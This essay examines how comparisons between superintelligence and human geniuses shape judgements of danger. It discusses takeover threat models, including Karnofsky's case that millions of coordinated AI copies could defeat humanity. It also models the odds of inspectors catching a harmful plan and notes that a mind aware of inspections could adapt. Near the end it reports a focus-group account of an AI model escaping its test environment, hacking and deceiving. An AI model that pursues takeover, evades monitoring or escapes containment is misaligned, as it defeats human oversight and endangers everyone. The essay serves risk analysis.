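Chaos can make prediction hard even when nothing is random. Imagine a pinball about 27 millimetres wide, and suppose that every bounce doubles any error in predicting its position. The number of bounces before an initial error e grows to the width of the ball is

$$\log_2\frac{27 \text{ mm}}{e}.$$

If someone measures the starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction becomes useless after about eight bounces. If they measure it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, the prediction still lasts for only 28 bounces.

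But pinball players don't need to predict 28 bounces. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that expert players keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the more chaotic parts of the table. If a player can see the ball and correct its path every four bounces, the error never grows beyond 1.6 millimetres. Similarly, people handle bad weather by building roofs as well as by forecasting it.

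Limits on prediction don't directly limit what a mind can achieve. But control requires some means of acting, such as a pinball player's flippers. Chaos limits an AI much more when it can only watch, or when other people are also influencing the outcome.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that superintelligence had an 80 to 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. But in his 2026 essay *2023*, named after the year he formed his views, he argues that even an extremely intelligent machine would be far from all-powerful, because intelligence isn't the same as knowledge.

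Ball imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 whom Aristotle raises in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would grow up to invent all of modern science, because most facts about the world don't follow from first principles. He also imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain, and says the only way to find out exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years is to wait. He takes this from the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn the result of some processes is to go through every step.

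A computer that goes through the same steps as nature can still go through them faster, which is how forecasters get tomorrow's weather today, so Wolfram's idea doesn't quite show that everyone has to wait. The harder problem is that nobody could measure the whole planet precisely enough or simulate it in full detail. A rough forecast might still be good enough for someone deciding where to build a town, and a mind with digging machines could set the course of some of the rivers itself.

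Some experiments that seemed unavoidable have also turned out to have shortcuts. As a character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* points out, biologists once had to make a protein and study it with X-rays to learn its shape, and now the AI program AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence. The example supports both sides, because AlphaFold needed many thousands of measured shapes to learn from, but nobody had to repeat the experiments for each new protein.

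Ball's argument about dispersed knowledge, which resembles one the economist Friedrich Hayek made about whole economies, is harder to answer. The chipmaker TSMC has information that Taiwanese law forbids it to publish, and knowledge that nobody has written down. No employee knows how the whole company works. An AI that had read the entire internet would still lack this knowledge and couldn't work it out by thinking.

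Smith offers a partial answer. He describes the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Rivals can't steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among the staff. But a company that wanted to catch up could record its own workers and machines with cameras, smart gloves and other sensors. An AI could study the recordings, suggest thousands of small changes and keep the ones that worked. The AI would need an enormous capacity for data more than exceptional intelligence. It would also need the company's permission and many failed attempts, so this approach would only reduce Ball's obstacle.

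This is one of three ways Smith thinks AI could matter enormously even if it never becomes much smarter than people. Another is that anyone with enough money can add more AI by building a data centre, while the number of human minds depends on how many children people have.

His third way is what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind conversation and made little progress, and then language models learned to converse without anyone finding them. Smith suspects that economies or turbulent air might work the same way. If he is right, however, cloud laws would be an example of a higher ceiling rather than an alternative to one, because a machine that could control things no group of humans can understand would be far more capable than the best humans. Smith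 himself says this would mean that Chollet is wrong.

### Better than people is enough

Ball concludes that a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over the world, because a takeover would require too much capital, hidden knowledge and interaction with unpredictable systems. *What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that an AI would only need to be better than the people opposing it, not omnipotent. The post argues that people judging AI should consider a future in which it might be running armies, laboratories and a billion robots, just as someone deciding whether to keep a tiger cub should consider what it will be like in a year.

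The reply is right that omnipotence is the wrong standard. But if people hand over armies and robots, much of the AI's power comes from what they gave it rather than from its greater intelligence. One commenter on the post thought the real question was how far intelligence helps with extremely difficult tasks. They were unsure about biological weapons but thought persuasion clearly wasn't that hard.

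Ball's obstacles are like the missing pieces in odds chess, where a player who is good enough can win despite starting with fewer pieces. People have played enough of these games to know roughly how good the player has to be, but nobody knows how much intelligence makes up for a lack of money, secret knowledge or legal authority.

### Mr Humman's top tier

Yudkowsky wrote *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* in November 2025 to mock the idea that there is little room above the human level. Mr Humman, an amateur in a small American town, believes he has reached the "top tier" of chess, where players have different strengths but nobody is really better than anyone else. When an international master called Assi visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. By the Elo formula, that would require a rating only 70 points below Assi's 2400.

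Humman loses badly, but he doesn't realise how badly. He notices that Assi moves quickly and plays three games at once, and admits he is impressed. He can't see that Assi's moves are better than his own, because he knows all the same rules and tactics and can't imagine what else there is to know. He even proposes that they play as a team, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Later he uses the same reasoning to explain why no machine could be much smarter than he is.

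People who compare superintelligence to a sped-up Einstein may be making a similar mistake, since speed is much easier to notice than quality. The story is also a good reason not to judge by introspection how much room for improvement is left, because someone far below a ceiling may feel the same as someone who has reached it.

Many readers disliked the story, including some who agreed with it. They found it long and condescending, and thought Humman too foolish to represent real opponents. One wrote that informed people argue about training methods and the speed of progress, and none of them reason like Humman. Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor certainly don't, since they accept that machines are far better than people at chess. They claim that other tasks are different, and a story about chess can't disprove that claim.

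Another reader defended a version of Humman's view. He thought that beyond some threshold all minds might be equivalent except in speed, efficiency and reliability, so an average person with pen, paper and perhaps a billion years could match any intellectual achievement. The reply was that such a person could work through a large AI's calculations by hand, but the AI would then understand the subject and the person might not. Some ideas might also be too large to fit into any human brain. Even if the reader was right, a mind that needed an hour would be better in every practical sense than one that needed a billion years.

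### Where the headroom is known

People can know exactly how much better than the best humans a mind could be at a task only when someone has proved what the best possible performance is. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that English draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The champion Marion Tinsley had lost fewer than ten serious games in over forty years, so he had little room to improve. For most other tasks, people can only measure how far machines have already surpassed humans, which gives a minimum for how much better a mind could be.

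| Task | What is known about the headroom |
|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | None |
| English draughts | Very little above the best player |
| Multiplying large tables of numbers | A factor of about 5 at a width of one million |
| Chess | Very large, probably around 1,000 Elo points so far |
| Proving theorems | Some, with no upper limit in principle |
| Choosing AI experiments | At least a factor of 2.3 |
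| Forecasting elections | Unknown, but limited by chance and missing data |
| Running a company, winning a war | Unknown |

The tasks in the last row combine many others. A general has to plan supply routes, a calculation machines already do well, and guess whether an ally will keep a promise, which is more like forecasting an election. A machine could be far better than the best humans at one and hardly better at the other, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to winning.

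## How the comparison affects judgements of danger from a misaligned AI

Someone who pictures a superintelligence as Einstein forms expectations about what it could do, how it would behave, and what people could do if it behaved badly. These expectations come from experience with human beings, much of which may not apply to a misaligned AI.

### What people assume when they picture a physicist

Einstein had human motives and a conscience. In 1939 he signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and he later regretted it. An AI might pick up some human motives from the writing it learns from. Amodei expects this, but he also warns that its motives could be alien. Sharing our motives would make an AI easier to predict, but it could still be dangerous. Von Neumann, for example, helped to design the atomic bomb and then favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

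Einstein also had only one body, which had to sleep and died at 76. An AI model doesn't age, and it can run on many computers at once, so stopping one copy leaves the others running. But its developers can pause it, put the same copy through thousands of tests and look at its internal workings, none of which anyone could have done to Einstein. People who picture an AI as someone like Einstein therefore overlook some of their own advantages as well as some of the AI's.

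Einstein, like everyone else, needed farmers, doctors and printers, so he couldn't have wrecked civilisation without suffering too. An AI depends on people even more at first, because it needs them to run power stations and chip factories and to repair its computers. But it doesn't need food, clean air or company, and its dependence would shrink as robots took over the work that keeps it running. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such robots.

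Einstein also had rivals of similar ability. The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the equations of general relativity in November 1915 and nearly finished first. If a physicist of that time had tried to seize power with a new discovery, others could have understood and copied it. An AI will have rivals too, as long as several companies have models of about the same strength. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, mention that AI systems may have to compete for users, who can then drop the ones they don't trust. Competition protects people less if one company gets far ahead, or if all the systems have the same fault.

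Finally, colleagues could check Einstein's reasoning. In 1936 he and Nathan Rosen submitted a paper arguing that gravitational waves don't exist, and a referee found a mistake in it. Einstein was offended and withdrew the paper, but he later corrected the argument and reversed its conclusion. Mathematicians can use a program to check an AI's proof, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. Nobody has a similar program for checking a business strategy or a plan to reorganise an army.

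### A harmless professor or an unlimited mind

Imagining a misaligned AI as a brilliant professor may lead people to underestimate its danger. Most people have met someone very clever and weren't frightened, so they may expect the AI to be harmless too. But professors are mostly harmless because they have consciences, bodies, employers and colleagues, not because they are intelligent. An AI with exactly Einstein's ability could be much more dangerous than Einstein if it lacked these restraints.

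An AI can be much smarter than people and still have limits. A chess program that no human can beat in an even game still loses to a strong grandmaster if it gives up enough pieces. Similarly, a defence against a misaligned AI can be worth having if it makes an attack slower, easier to notice or require more resources. People who reject the comparison with human geniuses sometimes imagine a mind with no limits, which could foresee every precaution and so make taking any seem pointless.

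Others find the unlimited mind so strange that they dismiss the risk. Nielsen (2025) observes in *ASI existential risk* that many people are used to controlling technology and find it hard to believe they could lose control of it. If they doubt that an AI could take over, they may conclude that superintelligence poses no existential risk of any kind. Nielsen thinks this is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power such a system would confer, whether a person or the machine uses that power. He also warns against trusting our sense of what is realistic. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

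Nielsen's description of superintelligence starts from the genius comparison. He imagines minds more capable than von Neumann or Einstein, then a million of them, each a thousand times faster. This usefully corrects the picture of a superintelligence as one professor in an office. The numbers and speed might make the AI dangerous even if each mind were no more capable than von Neumann or Einstein.

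### Several hundred million ordinary minds

Karnofsky makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He now works on safety policy at Anthropic, according to Clearer Thinking. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AIs would want to do this, and asks whether they would succeed if, for some strange reason, people kept building AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could, even if each was only about as capable as a person working remotely.

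His numbers come from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI and then to run it. Training takes far more. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for running one copy. The computers that trained the model could therefore run it for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\text{ per second}} = 10^{16}\text{ seconds} \approx 317 \text{ million years.}$$

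This is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion.

Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could do the work of highly paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders, and the money they earned could pay for more computers. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same computers. Their population might soon reach billions, and their economy might become as large as the human one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he spoke of tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines, which would do most of the world's thinking.

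The first estimate leaves out an advantage that even ordinary minds would have as software. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year, while a copy can work all of them. If a copy gets as much done in an hour as a person does, 317 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion employees. This total depends on the assumptions, however. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, and training required the same amount as before, there would be about 30 million copies.

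Numbers alone don't bring victory. Chickens, for example, outnumber people by about three to one. Three hundred million is also less than the US population, and a country of that size with no land, army or factories couldn't overthrow all the others just because its people were well educated. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on the AIs gaining resources and working together.

He asks readers who think that minds without bodies would be harmless to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them. He accepts that being able to switch off computers would help humanity, but doubts that it would be enough. He also expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can still start fighting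 quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

The most important objection is that many companies and governments will have AIs, so no single AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. That is true if the AIs do unite, but if half of them remained loyal to people, they could help to watch and resist the others. Copies of one model might well share the same goals, but this is less clear for models from different companies. His argument is a strong case that a large, united population of human-level AIs would be a threat to everyone, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely they are to unite.

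If Karnofsky is right, we can conclude that misaligned AI is dangerous without knowing how far a superintelligence would surpass Einstein. Someone who agrees with Chollet that people are already close to the best possible mind would still have to worry about several hundred million human-level AIs with the wrong goals. Patel's observation that clever individuals rarely hold power doesn't refute this argument, because Karnofsky is talking about a population.

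Uneven abilities are a more serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, which assumes that each copy of the AI can do anything a person can do from a computer. If every copy had the same weakness, adding another hundred million copies wouldn't correct it.

### What the size of the gap still decides

The size of the gap affects what people could do about a misaligned AI, even if it isn't needed to show that there is a danger. People's ability to understand the AI's plans, check its work and recover from a mistake might depend on whether they faced one genius, a country of 50 million geniuses, or a single mind far beyond any of them.

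Given time, other experts of similar ability could usually work out what a single human genius was doing and repair much of the damage afterwards. But one person can still do great harm before anybody notices, especially with powerful weapons.

An expert could still understand almost any single plan made by a country of geniuses, but the number of plans would make them hard to check. If each of 50 million geniuses wrote one page a day, and a human inspector took two minutes to read a page, reading everything would take more than 200,000 full-time inspectors. If the geniuses also thought at ten times human speed, a committee that took a month to respond to a problem would give them the equivalent of ten months to think about what to do next. Other AIs could help with the reading, but only if people had good reason to trust them.

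A mind far beyond the geniuses would cause a different problem, because people might not be able to understand its options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer first imagines an AI only somewhat better than people, which understands every subject as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could still usefully take part in its decisions. But he doubts that AI would stop at that level, and if it went much further, it might have options that no human concept describes. He suggests that quantum physics is already near the limit of what people can grasp, since they still have little intuitive understanding of it after a century.

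But quantum physics is also a reason for some hope, because people can sometimes check things they don't understand intuitively. Physicists disagree about what the theory means, but they can use it to make extremely accurate predictions and test them.

A simple model shows how these problems differ. Suppose a harmful plan takes n steps, people inspect a share c of them, and an inspector who sees a harmful step recognises it with probability r. If the steps are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

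$$1-(1-cr)^n.$$

With invented figures and a plan of 100 steps, this gives:

| | Steps inspected | Harmful steps recognised | Chance of catching the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One genius | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| Country of geniuses | 1% | 50% | 39% |
| Mind far beyond both | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The same mind, with full inspection | 100% | 1% | 63% |

Hiring more inspectors would help a great deal against the country. Against the far better mind, inspectors who checked everything would still miss more than a third of such plans, because they seldom recognise what they see. The real chances of catching any capable opponent are probably lower than these estimates, because the steps in a real plan wouldn't be independent and a mind that knew about the inspections could take them into account.

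People can sometimes get round this by testing results. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients even if no doctor knows why it works. But a trial only detects effects that somebody measures before it ends. Checking a proof by computer confirms that the theorem is true, but it can't reveal what else the proof's author is trying to do.

The difference between a country of geniuses and a far better mind matters most for whether people could recover from mistakes. As Nielsen notes, societies usually allow new technology and deal with problems as they come up. This works if early failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. A country of geniuses might make mistakes that people could recognise and correct if they acted quickly. A far better mind might make fewer obvious mistakes, and people might not realise that anything had gone wrong until it was too late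 to fix. Precautions after release, such as inspections and the power to withdraw a system, are therefore more useful against the country of geniuses, while people would have to rely much more on precautions taken before building the better mind.

### Ants, gorillas, chess programs and conquistadors

Writers who find the comparison with Einstein misleading have suggested several replacements. Conitzer, for example, imagines that ants have made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs narrated by the humans. He uses the scenario to explore what it would be like for people to control a mind whose plans they couldn't understand.

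In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study anything else, so they can't help when disease kills the colonies. In the second, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm them and release them beside the ants, who can't grasp what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection, and a fungus kills many of the ants. Later, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

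The comparison with ants shows that people may not always be able to tell a superintelligence what they want. In Conitzer's scenario, humans obey the ants but either do far too little or do things that the ants could never have asked for. But as he admits, people create AI, whereas ants didn't create humans. People can also ask questions, write things down and learn medicine over several generations, which ants can't. They once knew nothing about infection, and they learned about it with the same kind of brain. Conitzer accepts that people still have a lot to learn, but sees no reason to be confident that they could learn everything important.

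Apes are closer to us, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas for the comparison in his book *Human Compatible*. Grace and Young, who list him as a supporter of the general argument, illustrate it with an orangutan. Chapman disputes this argument, stated in terms of human power over chimpanzees. The comparison illustrates why a dangerous AI would not have to hate us. Few people hate gorillas, but gorillas lose their forests because people want the land and the timber.

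Grace and Young also list objections. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them, so intelligence doesn't always bring control. But elephants have no accumulated culture to build on, and an AI would start with ours. A better objection is that gorillas had no influence over what humans became, whereas people choose how to train an AI and can test it before they release it. The comparison with apes leaves this out and so makes the outcome look more certain than it is.

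People can have good reason to expect an AI to defeat them without knowing how it would do so, though they often treat not knowing as a reason not to worry. For example, someone playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can predict that they will lose. Nielsen recalls that Ke Jie, one of the best Go players ever, called a version of AlphaGo a "God of Go". Ke presumably couldn't have explained beforehand how it would beat him.

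But in chess both sides start with equal forces and have to obey the same rules, and neither can refuse to play. A new AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity, and people could change the rules or stop the game. A chess program also has no goals beyond the game, whereas a misaligned AI might.

The Spanish conquistadors show that a small group can defeat a large society without being better at everything. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. By this comparison, an AI would not need an enormous advantage, or control of an army, to become dangerous. But the example also makes conquest look easier than it was. European diseases had already killed many people, the Incas had just fought a civil war, and local allies did much of the fighting for the Spanish in both Peru and Mexico.

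People are also more likely to remember the expeditions that succeeded. About 300 men marched inland with Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida in 1528, and only four members of the expedition survived. An estimate of an AI's chances based on Pizarro alone relies on a case that was very favourable to the invader.

The conquistadors had the same kind of brains as their opponents, so others could copy their advantage. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries. Grace and Young also mention that most colonised countries eventually became independent. People might catch up with a country of geniuses by using similar AIs. But if the AIs' advantage were a better kind of mind, people couldn't learn it from them as the Mapuche learned to ride.

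Grace and Young also compare people to a child king. Henry VI of England inherited the throne before his first birthday, but he could hardly use his authority when only his advisers understood the decisions. The comparison is a useful reply to Patel's point that power comes from authority, because people could keep all legal authority over AI and still depend on it to tell them their options. But Henry's advisers were rivals who watched one another, and he grew up. People who depended on an AI would need other ways of judging its advice.

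### How such comparisons affect audiences

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of research suggesting that metaphors for subjects such as crime and illness can affect people's behaviour without their noticing. This gives psychologists reason to expect that comparing superintelligence to human geniuses would change people's views too. But nobody appears to have asked some people to imagine Einstein, others a country of geniuses and others an ant facing a human, and then measured how dangerous each group thinks a misaligned AI would be.

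The closest test is a poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Around 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or powerless, read one of eleven arguments and then answered again. Among the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

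The argument that compares AI to a second species had less effect than arguments about human processes getting out of control, such as events moving too fast or people inventing terrible weapons. An appeal to expert opinion had the least effect. These results are very uncertain, and AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy. One of the eleven arguments was a control that said AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. In an early round, the poll also listed counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. This suggests that many people had no settled view.

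Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans. One text used Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Of its readers, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. If the readers were evenly divided among the texts, that was 13 people out of 25, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson also relied on asking people after they read the text whether it had changed their minds, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

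*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it as if it were human, using answers from 815 Americans. Some had read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others had read about "the mechanisms behind them". Others read similar pairs of texts about recommendation systems. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. When people were asked whether humans might lose control of AI, the combined results for both technologies favoured no effect, but the results for language models alone were inconclusive.

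Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about catastrophic dangers. These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but there was no clear evidence that their views on losing control of AI changed. Content therefore mattered more than style, at least after one session. The experiment doesn't show whether picturing AI as Einstein matters, because a comparison with Einstein conveys a level of ability as well as a human manner.

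A whole talk can have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event where Soares presented his and Yudkowsky's book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people had to choose from wide ranges. The average rose by only about six percentage points. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the talk included many arguments, so the survey doesn't test the effect of any one comparison.

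*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Studying the safety arguments may have made some experts more worried, or those already worried may have been more likely to study them.

Campaigners have found that the most extreme dangers are hard to make believable. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk did worse than every other theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. They argue that people have no experience of anything like an AI takeover, and that films have made it seem like a story about supervillains. They contrast this with the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, whose viewers knew about Hiroshima and often remembered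 bombed cities.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that describing a real event can make the danger more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round in which warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second round replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Catastrophic risks now seemed much more plausible to both groups. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole change. Participants still used fiction to make sense of it, including *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

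Other large studies have tested comparisons for AI but haven't covered this question. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 Americans. In interviews, its researchers compared AI to such things as an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. All the comparisons were meant to explain how AI makes predictions or reproduces bias, and none described a mind better than ours.

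This leaves the complaint in *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* largely unanswered. The essay compares the danger to a household gas leak, which people can't smell unless the supplier adds a scent to the gas. It asks for a description that would frighten a reader as much as being in an enclosure with a charging lion. One reader suggested Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars. The writer replied that they had seen an animated version and found that it made superintelligence easier to grasp, but had then forgotten about it.

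A more frightening comparison isn't necessarily more accurate. The lion is memorable because everyone knows what it wants and what it will do next, and Einstein is memorable for similar reasons. People wouldn't know these things about a misaligned superintelligence. A campaigner who found an equally vivid replacement would still have to check what new assumptions it introduced.
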